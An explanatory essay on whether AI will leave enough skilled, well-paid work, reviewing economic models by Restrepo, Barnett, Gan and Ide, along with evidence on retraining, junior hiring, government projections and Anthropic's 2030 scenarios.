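Here α is the number of units of computing AI needs to match an hour of a person's work. If α is 5, 100 units of computing do as much as 20 hours of human work. If AI can't do the work, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all work, including physical work and therapy, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

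The model separates what Restrepo calls "bottleneck" work, which is essential to growth, from "supplementary" work. If bottleneck work doesn't expand with the economy, either growth stops or the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which might include hospitality, design, customer support and judging court cases. Both groups contain skilled jobs, and Restrepo says the boundary between them will depend on what people in the future want.

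In the long run, AI does every kind of essential work, though people may do some of it too. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any essential work for people alone. Suppose AI generated all the electricity and people maintained all the power lines. As computing grew, AI could generate ten times as much electricity, but the same number of people couldn't maintain ten times as many lines. It would then be worth using some of the computing for maintenance.

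Once AI does all the essential work, human work is valuable because it saves computing. In the simplest case, where all work is essential, the economy's total income, Y, is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is now the economy's total computing power, H is the computing needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the output of one unit of computing. Each worker earns A times the computing needed to replace them. People who can do several tasks choose the one that would take AI the most computing.

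Suppose there are 100 workers, each of whom saves one unit of computing an hour, and a unit produces $50 of output.

| Computing power | Total income per hour | Pay per worker | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $10,000 | $50 | 50% |
| 900 units | $50,000 | $50 | 10% |
| 9,900 units | $500,000 | $50 | 1% |

If these workers earned $40 before AI, their pay has risen by a quarter, but all the later growth goes to the owners of computing.

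People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate their jobs, because otherwise employers would use AI. Supplementary work can therefore last for a long time, but its pay can't grow as fast as the economy.

The accountant's fall from $40 to $4 looks much worse than this because it is measured in dollars, while Restrepo measures pay by what it can buy. If AI needs a tenth of the computing for every kind of work, each unit of computing produces ten times as much, so prices also fall to a tenth and the accountant's $4 buys what $40 did before. Accountants lose out if AI gets cheaper faster at accounting than at producing what accountants buy.

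Restrepo also argues that workers' total pay can't be lower than in an economy without AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output, so in a competitive economy they would already have moved. But this argument applies only to total pay, so a translator whose work AI can do with very little computing could still lose most of their income while other workers gain.

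### Almost all the work, or all of it

In Restrepo's model, people's pay before AI can do everything depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, employers first automate the tasks that need the least of it, and workers gradually move to other tasks. Total wages rise throughout, although pay for a particular skill can fall for a while. If computing is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, employers automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Pay may then jump up or down, and a group of workers always sees its pay drop when AI becomes able to do the last task they could do.

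Workers can be very well paid just before AI replaces them, because only they can do something the rest of the economy needs. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, describes a similar path, in which wages rise until automation reaches a threshold and then suddenly collapse. High pay for skilled workers would therefore not be good evidence that their jobs were safe.

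A similar temporary premium may already exist in construction. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* that workers building data centres earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites. This may be because AI companies need a lot of wiring, which AI can't yet do, but hard deadlines and a shortage of electricians could also explain much of the difference.

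### What the results depend on

| Restrepo's result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| AI does every kind of essential work | AI can do all work at some finite cost, and computing keeps growing |
| Pay matches the computing a worker saves | Employers compete for workers, and enough computing can replace anything a person offers |
| Workers' total pay is higher than without AI | Markets are competitive, and only computing and human skill are scarce |
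| Workers' share of income approaches zero | Computing grows without limit, but the number of workers doesn't |

The reassuring result about total pay is weaker than it sounds. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that it compares pay with what workers would earn in an economy with no automation at all. Today's workers already use computers, which make many of them more productive. Their pay could therefore fall when AI takes over the rest of their work and still be higher than it would have been without computers. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth.

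The labour share might also stop falling while it is still well above zero. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power can keep growing as it has, because chip components are approaching the size of atoms and chips improve more slowly than they used to. They cite a 2024 estimate that employing people would stay cheaper for decades for many visual tasks that computers can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. AI has become much more versatile since then, so some of these tasks may already be cheaper to automate.

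Computing is scarce today by one measure. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹, enough to match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But AI doesn't need to imitate a whole brain to draft a contract, so the ceiling on a lawyer's pay could fall long before computers match people's total brainpower.

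### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Restrepo's result about total pay can fail if land or energy runs short. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that the chance of wages falling too low to keep a person alive is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Barnett starts with a standard formula for an economy's output, Y:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

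L is labour, which now includes AI workers, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how much labour and capital contribute. In a competitive market, pay equals what one more worker adds to output:

pay = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI makes the workforce ten times larger but the number of factories and roads stays the same, pay falls by 60 percent because each worker has less to work with. If capital also grows tenfold, pay doesn't change. But the supply of land is fixed. If land has an exponent of 0.1, which reduces b to 0.3, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers pay by 21 percent.

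Better technology can make up for this fall in pay. In the last example, a 26 percent improvement would be enough, and AI might achieve that quickly by speeding up research. Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AI can do everything. But eventually there may be little left to invent, while the number of AI workers keeps growing.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the workforce shrank. This limit disappears if AI can do the same work, because employers could lower pay to what it costs to run the AI. That is mostly the cost of energy, and it might be less than a person needs to buy food.

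Smith also takes seriously the risk that owners of AI might bid up energy until other people could not afford fuel or food, much as farming businesses buy most of the Colorado River's water while some nearby households run short. Smith expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI's owners or limiting how much energy it can use. Governments may not need to act, because chips are so expensive to make that energy isn't the only limit on computing. The cost of a chip factory roughly doubles every four years.

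Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. But people who rent their homes might not benefit, since the gains could go entirely to landlords.

Separately, people may be hard to fit into work designed for AI. Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, pointed out in a conversation with Patel that the O-ring model can also work against people. In the earlier example of a financial report with five tasks, an AI that gets each task right 99 percent of the time produces 95 sound reports out of 100. If a person who is right 90 percent of the time takes over one task, only 86 are sound, so a company might turn down the person's help even if it were free.

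In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages could collapse but still expect most people to be much better off, because people could also have income from investments and other sources. That would solve the problem of low pay only for those who had such income.

### When customers want a person

The ceiling on pay doesn't apply in the same way if customers want a person to do the work. Machines have been able to play the piano for 130 years, but hotels still hire pianists. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group think tank, adds that bars pay even terrible bands to play live, although recordings of the greatest musicians are almost free.

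In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind gives several reasons why people may prefer that a human do certain work. People admire human achievement, which helps explain why chess is so popular even though computers beat every player. A dying person may want a companion who can feel what they are going through. People may also think it wrong for a machine to sentence a criminal, however fair its decisions are.

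These preferences may not last. Few patients would insist on a human doctor if AI were far better at finding cancer. Restrepo similarly argues that people who now want a human therapist might switch to an AI that was available at any hour and knew them perfectly. Susskind thinks a moral objection can last only if it doesn't depend on the AI's results. Trammell expects rules that reserve work for human judges and licensed professionals to disappear eventually, because societies that let AI do this work would outcompete those that don't.

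*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) argues instead that some work will stay human however cheap computing becomes, because AI learns from records and no record contains what a teacher senses when a pupil stops listening. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design consultants after its chatbot began handling about 47 percent of customer enquiries, but this doesn't show that AI can't do the new work. A model without feelings could still learn from recordings how pupils or customers respond, so customers' preference for dealing with a person may protect jobs better than any limit on what AI can learn.

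### What people pay for the human touch

There is little direct evidence on how much more people will pay for human work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised a print's value by 44 percent if a person had made it and by 21 percent if AI had. Bidders seem to see AI's work as easy to copy even when it is unique. But the experiment measured the value of owning something rare, so it is a poor guide to what people would pay for a human nurse or tax adviser.

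In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas concludes that if AI makes people richer, they will spend more of their money on work where human contact is part of the product.

In the Forethought essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell doubts this because comparing rich and poor households at one moment leaves out products that don't exist yet. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. People did become far richer, but they spent the money on new products such as cars and phones, and singers still receive a negligible share. Trammell accepts that a concert by robots would not be the same product as a concert by people. The question is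 how much of their income people will spend on human concerts when AI keeps inventing alternatives.

### How many of these jobs are skilled?

Imas estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. That is about 29 percent of all jobs, and slightly fewer than the 50.8 million jobs that typically need a degree. If only half the jobs in these services needed a degree, the services would have to double in size to replace all of today's degree-level jobs.

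Many of the jobs that customers prefer a person to do need little training. Autor (2024) points out that restaurant servers and childcare workers are usually near the bottom of the pay scale. Starbucks recently hired more baristas per store after deciding that it had automated too much, according to Imas. The hiring is good evidence that customers like being served by a person, but it didn't create skilled jobs.

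Wong's data are more encouraging. Wong scored 746 occupations by how much they involve caring for, teaching, persuading or negotiating with people. High-scoring occupations also tended to need more complex thinking (a correlation of 0.55), which usually goes with higher pay. Registered nurses, primary school teachers and managers all scored high. But these scores describe jobs before AI takes over their analytical tasks. A high score also doesn't mean that customers insist on a person. Customer service representatives scored high too, and AI is already taking over much of their work.

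Imas imagines a doctor who leaves everything to AI except explaining the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients want someone who understands the disease and can question the AI's advice, the doctor will still need years of medical training. But if they mainly want kindness, a hospital could hire someone with a few months' training and pay them much less. Imas says economists have not yet collected data on how much customers would pay to keep a person in each part of a job.

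## Can most people reach the skilled jobs that remain?

Many people may not reach the skilled jobs that remain, even if there are enough of them. Employers want experienced staff who can direct AI and check its work, but they are cutting the junior jobs in which people get that experience. Retraining raises many adults' pay, though not always by getting them into skilled work. AI could let people with less training do expert work, but employers have so far shown little sign of hiring them for it.

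### How beginners become experts

An auditor learns to spot a suspicious account partly by preparing hundreds of ordinary ones. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, builds on this idea with a model that divides work into execution, which produces a first version, and evaluation, which judges whether that version is correct and fit for use. In the model, AI takes over more execution as it improves. Gan assumes that people keep some evaluation however good AI gets, because someone must certify the work and be liable for it.

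If *e* is the share of a job that is execution, *s* is the human labour that each unit of execution still needs, and *r* is the share of evaluation that stays human, then the labour needed for a fixed amount of output is:

H = e × s + (1 − e) × r

If *r* is 0.5 and AI cuts *s* from 1 to 0.9, a job that is 60 percent execution needs 7.5 percent less labour, and one that is 40 percent execution needs 5.7 percent less. Beginners usually do more of the execution, so they lose more work.

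The number of senior staff, S, depends on how many beginners companies hired years earlier:

S next year = (1 − δ) × S + μ × N

Here δ is the share of senior staff who leave each year, N is the number of beginners hired L years ago, and μ is the fraction of them who become senior. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior staff, 3.3 percent of them leave each year, and beginners take ten years to become senior. Companies then cut junior hiring by 40 percent.

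| Years after the cut | Senior staff |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | about 890 |
| 31 | about 800 |
| Eventually | 600 |

Employers don't notice a shortage of experts for ten years, and then they need another ten to train new ones. The later experts may also be worse at judging work because they had less practice doing it.

Nobody can test this prediction yet, because the beginners whom AI may have shut out would not be senior by now. Gan tested some earlier steps, using scores for 19,265 job task descriptions. American white-collar occupations that involve more execution have grown more slowly since 2012, but the gap did not clearly widen after 2022. The gap also mostly reflects differences between broad groups, such as office support and health care, so it is poor evidence that AI is responsible. Young workers' employment in these occupations did not fall detectably either, though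 this test could not detect a fall in hiring.

Some evidence suggests that when work becomes easier to produce, the people who check it come under pressure. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers under review at a leading machine-learning conference rose from 1,565 to 19,474. The organisers kept the number of reviews per paper at about four, partly by requiring authors to review. But the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439, and reviewers became less confident in their judgements.

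Gan's assumption about evaluation is also uncertain because AI is getting better at checking work. If AI takes over most evaluation, the economy will not run short of experts, but the senior jobs that beginners hoped to reach will be gone.

AI may not be the main reason junior jobs are disappearing. Gan cites a 2026 study by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who found that the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do from home. When they accounted for remote work, AI's apparent effect on hiring shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

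### Why companies train too few people

A company that trains a beginner can't stop a rival from hiring them afterwards. To keep them, it must pay them close to what a rival would, so most of the benefit of the training goes to the worker. Each company would therefore rather hire experts trained elsewhere, even though all companies need someone to train beginners.

Workers can solve this problem by paying for their own training, usually by accepting long hours and low wages at first. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) explains that AI makes this harder because beginners do routine work in exchange for training, and AI makes that work less valuable.

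Suppose a beginner does work worth $80,000 a year, earns $60,000 and takes up $20,000 of senior colleagues' time. The company breaks even. If AI can do the same work for $30,000, the beginner's work is worth only that much to the company, which now loses $50,000 a year by employing them. It would break even only if the beginner accepted $10,000 a year. Accepting that wage could pay off over a whole career, but few people could live on it, and banks are reluctant to lend against future skill because they can't repossess it.

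In Ide's model, AI can do harm even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. Beginners learn most from the best experts. If those experts use AI instead of beginners, the beginners learn from weaker mentors and later pass on less to the next generation. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. AI could have the opposite effect if it saved the best experts so much time that they ran more projects and took on more beginners. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic version better.

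At least one large company, IBM, has said it will hire more beginners. Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) reported in February that the increase would include software developers. Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so the company had to rewrite them. According to Fortune, LaMoreaux also said the most successful companies in three to five years would be those that had "doubled down on entry-level hiring". This was a plan, not a count of people hired. IBM is also large enough that it can probably promote many of the people it trains, which a small company can't.

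Redesigning junior jobs could help. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asked respondents whether they would use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. One version of the question described standardised tasks, and the other described tasks that need judgement and knowledge of the context. The answers depended on the tasks, not just on the job being junior. But beginners need some skill before an employer will trust their judgement, and they used to gain it by doing the standardised tasks.

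### Retraining and moving

Experienced workers who lose their jobs in a mass layoff often never fully recover their earnings. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) studied workers in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with the same employer. Six years after a mass layoff, they still earned about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs gave up the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8 percent.

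Workers lose less when their occupation shrinks slowly. Per-Anders Edin and colleagues (2023) found that Swedish workers in occupations that later shrank earned only about 2 to 5 percent less in total over 28 years than similar workers. AI has so far reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs, so this finding may be the better guide for people who already have skilled jobs, though we can learn little from it about people who never get one.

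Training can replace some of the lost income. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, estimates that government-funded training in the United States raised the earnings of people from AI-exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moves into occupations less exposed to AI.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examined over 23 million records from the main federal training programme and found that participants rarely moved into work that was harder to automate. Many went back to their old field. Their wages often rose, but people tend to enroll just after their pay has dropped, so some of this recovery may have happened without training.

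The two studies disagree partly because the first measures a job's exposure to AI and the second measures how routine the job is. A customer service agent who retrains as a forklift driver moves to a job that AI can do much less of, but the new job is still fairly routine. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), customer service agents, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common AI-exposed trainees, and the least exposed included movers and packagers. So a trainee can move to a job less exposed to AI and earn more without ending up in skilled work.

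In randomised trials, the training programmes with the best results prepare people for particular jobs that local employers want to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials of four such programmes in America. The programmes raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent, mainly by getting people into better-paid occupations and industries. They taught technical skills and workplace habits, and helped with practical problems such as childcare. But they screened applicants and turned many away, so their results don't show what would happen if everyone enrolled. Some trained people for junior IT and office jobs, which AI now threatens.

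The gains from retraining may not last. Benjamin Hyman (2018) found that American workers who got help after losing their jobs to imports, including long training courses, earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. If AI changes which skills are valuable faster than trade did, the gains could disappear sooner.

Some people could find skilled work by moving, but many don't move. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2021) found that the American areas hit hardest by Chinese imports in the 2000s still had lower employment in 2019, and that few people had left. Remote work lets some people take a skilled job in another city without moving, but it helps beginners less because employers are reluctant to train them remotely.

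### How many adults have the skills?

The United States already has more graduates than degree-level jobs, so a shortage of degrees does not keep most people out of skilled work. People's skills vary much more than their qualifications suggest. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries, mostly in 2022 and 2023.

In literacy, 28 percent of Americans scored at the lowest levels, compared with an average of 26 percent across participating OECD countries. At best, these people could understand short texts and lists with clearly marked information. In numeracy, 34 percent of Americans scored at the lowest levels, compared with an average of 25 percent. They could do simple sums with whole numbers or money but often struggled with problems that needed several steps. Only about one in eight Americans reached the top two literacy levels, where people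 can evaluate long, dense texts.

Checking a long report written by AI may well require a score close to the top levels. About one in eight working-age adults reach those levels, roughly half as many people as there are degree-level jobs in the country. Most of today's degree-level jobs clearly don't need such high scores, but skilled work could be open to far fewer people if employers left people only the tasks that do.

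Nearly 60 percent of American adults scored between these extremes. Whether most people can have skilled work depends largely on what this group can do with more training or better tools. Tests of reading and arithmetic don't measure much of what skilled jobs require, such as an electrician's dexterity or a nurse's skill with patients. But the trend is discouraging, since the share of Americans at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023.

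### Could AI let people with less training do expert work?

Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, argues that AI could reverse what computers did to the job market. Computers are good at following written rules, so they replaced many clerks. They also gave professionals faster access to information, which made their decisions more valuable. AI learns from examples, so it can pick up judgement that experts use but can't fully put into words. It could then guide people with less training through decisions that only doctors, lawyers or software engineers make today.

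Autor adds that these people would still need a foundation of training. A nail gun, for example, saves a roofer time but is dangerous in the hands of someone who has never used one. Autor calls the argument "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

Early studies of AI at work gave this idea good support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) studied about 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents solved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Beginners and the least skilled agents solved 34 percent more, while the most experienced gained very little. After two months, beginners with the assistant performed as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

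Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a randomised trial with management consultants. On tasks that suited AI, it improved the work of below-average consultants by 43 percent and that of above-average ones by 17 percent. But on a task the researchers chose because AI would get it wrong, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. In a trial in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited, while those who had been struggling did worse. Both results fit Autor's point about the nail gun, although today's models make far fewer mistakes.

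Employers' later hiring decisions fit the argument much less well. Customer service, where AI helped beginners so much, is among the occupations where young people have lost the most jobs. Companies that bought GitHub Copilot cut junior hiring but not senior hiring. Gan also reports that employers on a Chinese job site have raised their education and experience requirements in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that applicants for these jobs now get fewer positive replies.

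One reason is that if each beginner can handle 34 percent more calls, a quarter fewer beginners can handle the same number of calls. Another is that people no longer have to operate AI at every step. Ide describes research with Eduard Talamàs suggesting that AI helps the least knowledgeable workers most when it can't work alone, and the most knowledgeable most when it can. The early trials tested assistants that couldn't work alone, but an expert can now direct several agents without a beginner's help.

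Even if Autor is right, wider access to expert work would probably lower its pay. Autor would welcome this, because it would reduce inequality and make services such as legal help cheaper. There would be enough skilled work if that means work that uses people's training, but not if the work must also pay as well as it did before. Autor and Thompson are more cautious and warn that AI could instead make most people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable.

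### What governments could do about a shortfall

Under **wage insurance**, the government pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. The United States has tried this for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below 50. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the next few years, and the programme appears to have paid for itself. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes a related kind of insurance for workers affected by AI.

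The main objection is that wage insurance makes it easier to leave skilled work but doesn't create any. It also does nothing for graduates who never get a skilled job, because they have no earlier wage to insure. A drop in junior jobs would hurt these graduates most.

**Subsidised training posts.** Governments could instead pay companies to train beginners. This directly addresses the problem that rivals can hire the people a company trains. But the subsidy may have to be large. In the earlier example, the company loses $50,000 a year on each beginner, so a $10,000 grant would change little.

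The main objection is that much of the money would go to companies for training they would have done anyway. If 60 of every 100 subsidised posts would have existed without the subsidy, a grant of $50,000 per post costs $125,000 for each extra post. The design of the subsidy matters too. In England, the government introduced a levy on large employers in 2017, which they could get back by spending it on apprenticeships. The number of new apprentices fell by about a quarter in the first full year, and companies spent more of the money on higher-level courses, often for existing staff.

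**Public jobs.** Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, argues that full employment should be the goal if AI destroys many jobs. Sperling, who was chief economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, opposes sharing AI's profits through equal payments to everyone, because this would leave people without the purpose and social contact of work and use up money that could create jobs. Full employment also gives workers more power to demand higher wages. The precedent is the New Deal of the 1930s, when the government hired unemployed people for public works even though sending them cheques might have cost much less. Young men in one of these programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives.

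The new jobs would be in care, education and public services. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling points out that 8 million American pupils attend schools without a counsellor, and that schools have only one psychologist for every 1,127 pupils. The country has only about 1.5 million skilled support workers for people with disabilities, and around 40 percent of them leave within a year, often for better pay elsewhere. The government could, for example, fund or subsidise 20 million jobs at $75,000 each.

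The main objection is that this would cost $1.5 trillion a year. Sperling replies that paying everyone a basic income would cost over $3 trillion, and that some of the jobs would save money later by keeping people out of hospital or prison. But those savings would come slowly, and the plan depends on AI producing a lot of taxable income.

It is also unclear how many of the 20 million jobs would be skilled. Hiring one counsellor for every 250 pupils in the schools that have none would create 32,000 jobs. Doubling the number of school psychologists would add roughly 44,000, since American public schools have about 50 million pupils. Both jobs need long training, but these new posts would make up less than half a percent of the 20 million. Most of the rest would probably have to be in care, where many jobs now need little training, so the plan would create many skilled jobs only if governments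 also gave care workers more training and better pay.

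## How many skilled jobs do forecasts expect?

The US government expects most skilled occupations to keep growing until 2035, with the number of software developers rising by about a tenth. Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 range from an effect too small to notice to the loss of more than a fifth of knowledge jobs. The government's projections differ from Anthropic's scenarios mainly because the government assumes that technology will advance at its usual pace and that the economy will be at full employment, while Anthropic's model allows both assumptions to fail.

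### The official projections

In *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of American jobs to grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That is a rise of 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade. The table shows the bureau's figures for some of the occupations that AI could affect most.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Jobs in 2035 | Change |
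|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 276,000 | 371,000 | +34.6% |
| Software developers | 1,718,000 | 1,893,000 | +10.2% |
| Management analysts | 1,077,000 | 1,186,000 | +10.1% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 377,000 | 404,000 | +7.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,595,000 | 1,675,000 | +5.0% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 405,000 | 404,000 | −0.3% |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1,532,000 | 1,447,000 | −5.6% |
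| Computer programmers | 111,000 | 103,000 | −7.3% |

Computer, scientific and medical professions are all projected to grow about twice as fast as total employment, so the skilled share of jobs would probably rise a little. But the 175,000 new developer jobs make up only 3 percent of all new jobs. Services for elderly and disabled people add 625,000, many of them for home carers who need little training.

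The bureau expects some jobs with high AI exposure to grow. Web developers and customer service representatives are both in its most exposed group, but TechInformed reports that the bureau expects nearly 4 percent more web developers and 5 percent fewer customer service representatives.

### How the bureau makes them

The bureau first projects how many people will want to work. It assumes full employment in the final year of the projection, so the number of jobs follows from the number of workers. It then divides the jobs among industries, and each industry's jobs among occupations. For example, if banks employ 10,000 people and 4 percent are developers, they have 400 developers. If the bureau expects banks to employ 10,500 people in ten years and the developers' share to reach 4.4 percent, it projects 462 developers.

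AI affects the projections mainly through these shares. In last year's projections, the bureau raised developers' share because more and more devices contain software. It lowered programmers' share because automation makes programmers more efficient and other computer workers are taking over their tasks.

The bureau adjusts its projections for a new technology only when the evidence is convincing. For example, in the early 2000s it projected a decline in photo-processing jobs because digital cameras were already replacing film. It has no data on which industries AI will make most productive, so it assumes that productivity will grow as it has in the past. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projections would show more output but the same number of jobs.

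These projections therefore can't predict mass unemployment, whatever AI does. The bureau warns that if technology advances much faster than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

It has already become less optimistic about developers.

| Projection | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% |
| 2024–34 | +15.8% | −6.0% |
| 2025–35 | +10.2% | −7.3% |

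Last year the bureau expected 1.96 million developers in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. It now expects 1.89 million in 2035, about 69,000 fewer even with an extra year of growth. Its projection for total employment did not worsen, so the cut is specific to software. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists computer occupations among those the bureau expects AI to change most, but doesn't give AI's share of the cut.

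### How accurate they have been

The bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* found that its projections for 2014 to 2024 were right 86 percent of the time about whether an occupational group would grow or shrink. They were less accurate about the amount of change. Occupations grew by 12.9 percent on average, while the bureau had projected 6.5 percent. The bureau also compared its projections with a simple guess that every occupation would keep its share of total employment. For detailed occupations, the projections' total error was only about 7 percent smaller.

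The bureau correctly predicted the direction of change in software jobs but greatly underestimated its size. It projected that from 2014 to 2024 the number of developers would grow by 17 percent, to about 1.3 million, and the number of programmers would shrink by 8 percent, to about 300,000. In 2024 there were 1.69 million developers and 121,000 programmers. Statisticians redrew some occupational categories during that period, which accounts for part of both errors.

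Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, also found that the mix of occupations has historically changed two to three times as much as the bureau projected. For example, the bureau expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23 percent, but it grew by 553 percent. The current projections are therefore a better guide to which occupations will grow than to how much they will grow, and even whether an occupation will grow is less certain if AI breaks with past trends.

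### Anthropic's three scenarios

News reports in September 2026 said AI could eliminate one in five white-collar jobs within four years. The figure comes from the most severe of three scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which is based on the technical report *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

In the model, AI can speed up a task, take it over or leave it unchanged, and it can create new tasks for people. Workers who lose their jobs look for work in other occupations, which takes time. The three scenarios differ in AI's abilities and in how quickly employers adopt it.

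| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI by 2030 | Has about as much effect as the internet did | Can do half of knowledge work, mostly alone, but employers use it for less | Outperforms people at most knowledge tasks and creates almost no new ones |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | Up 0.1 points | Within the historical range | Nearly 12% |
| Labour share (now about 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

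In the substantial scenario, 25 of every 1,000 American workers lose knowledge jobs by 2030. Of these 25, 18 have found work in other occupations by then and 7 are still looking. Knowledge employment falls by about 4 percent in this scenario, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts the fall at more than 20 percent in the extreme scenario. Knowledge workers' pay is roughly flat in the substantial scenario and falls by more than 10 percent in the extreme one.

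Anthropic counts 62 percent of workers as knowledge workers, including call-centre agents, but only 30 percent of jobs typically need a degree. The scenarios therefore don't show how many of the lost jobs are skilled.

Workers as a group gain almost no income in any scenario. In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32.4 percent larger than it would be without AI, but workers receive 45.2 percent of it instead of 60 percent, so their total income is about the same (1.324 × 45.2 ≈ 60). In the substantial scenario, their total income is about 1 percent higher.

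The extreme scenario assumes that AI helps build better AI and that companies adopt it quickly. None of the scenarios includes highly capable robots, so demand for manual work rises. Displaced coders may then have to become electricians or nurses, which are skilled jobs that take years to learn. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and any government response.

Eighteen outside economists, including Autor and Restrepo, commented on a draft. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, or that the modest scenario understated what is already visible. Anthropic says these criticisms remain unresolved.

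Anthropic sells the technology it is forecasting, and a scenario in which AI makes the economy a third larger is good publicity. It also plans to use the research in its policy proposals. These interests are a reason to examine the assumptions, which largely determine the results, though they don't make the arithmetic wrong. Anthropic gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so the extreme one shows only what very capable AI could do to jobs.

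### Amodei's warning

In spring 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts this with a forecast by the bank Goldman Sachs that unemployment would rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjusted. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, a half-point rise would add about 850,000 unemployed people, while a rate of 10 to 20 percent would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed in total.

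The earliest date in Amodei's range has passed, and the latest is spring 2030. Rainey put unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, well below the rates Amodei predicted. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Entry-level work has weakened, but by much less than half. In the ADP payroll records, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by about 11 percent by June.

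Amodei's warning could still come true, but most of the change would have to happen in the next three and a half years. Among Anthropic's scenarios, only the extreme one reaches 10 percent unemployment. Amodei said only that AI "could" do this, so he would not strictly be wrong if it hasn't happened by the end of 2030.

### What economists and the public expect

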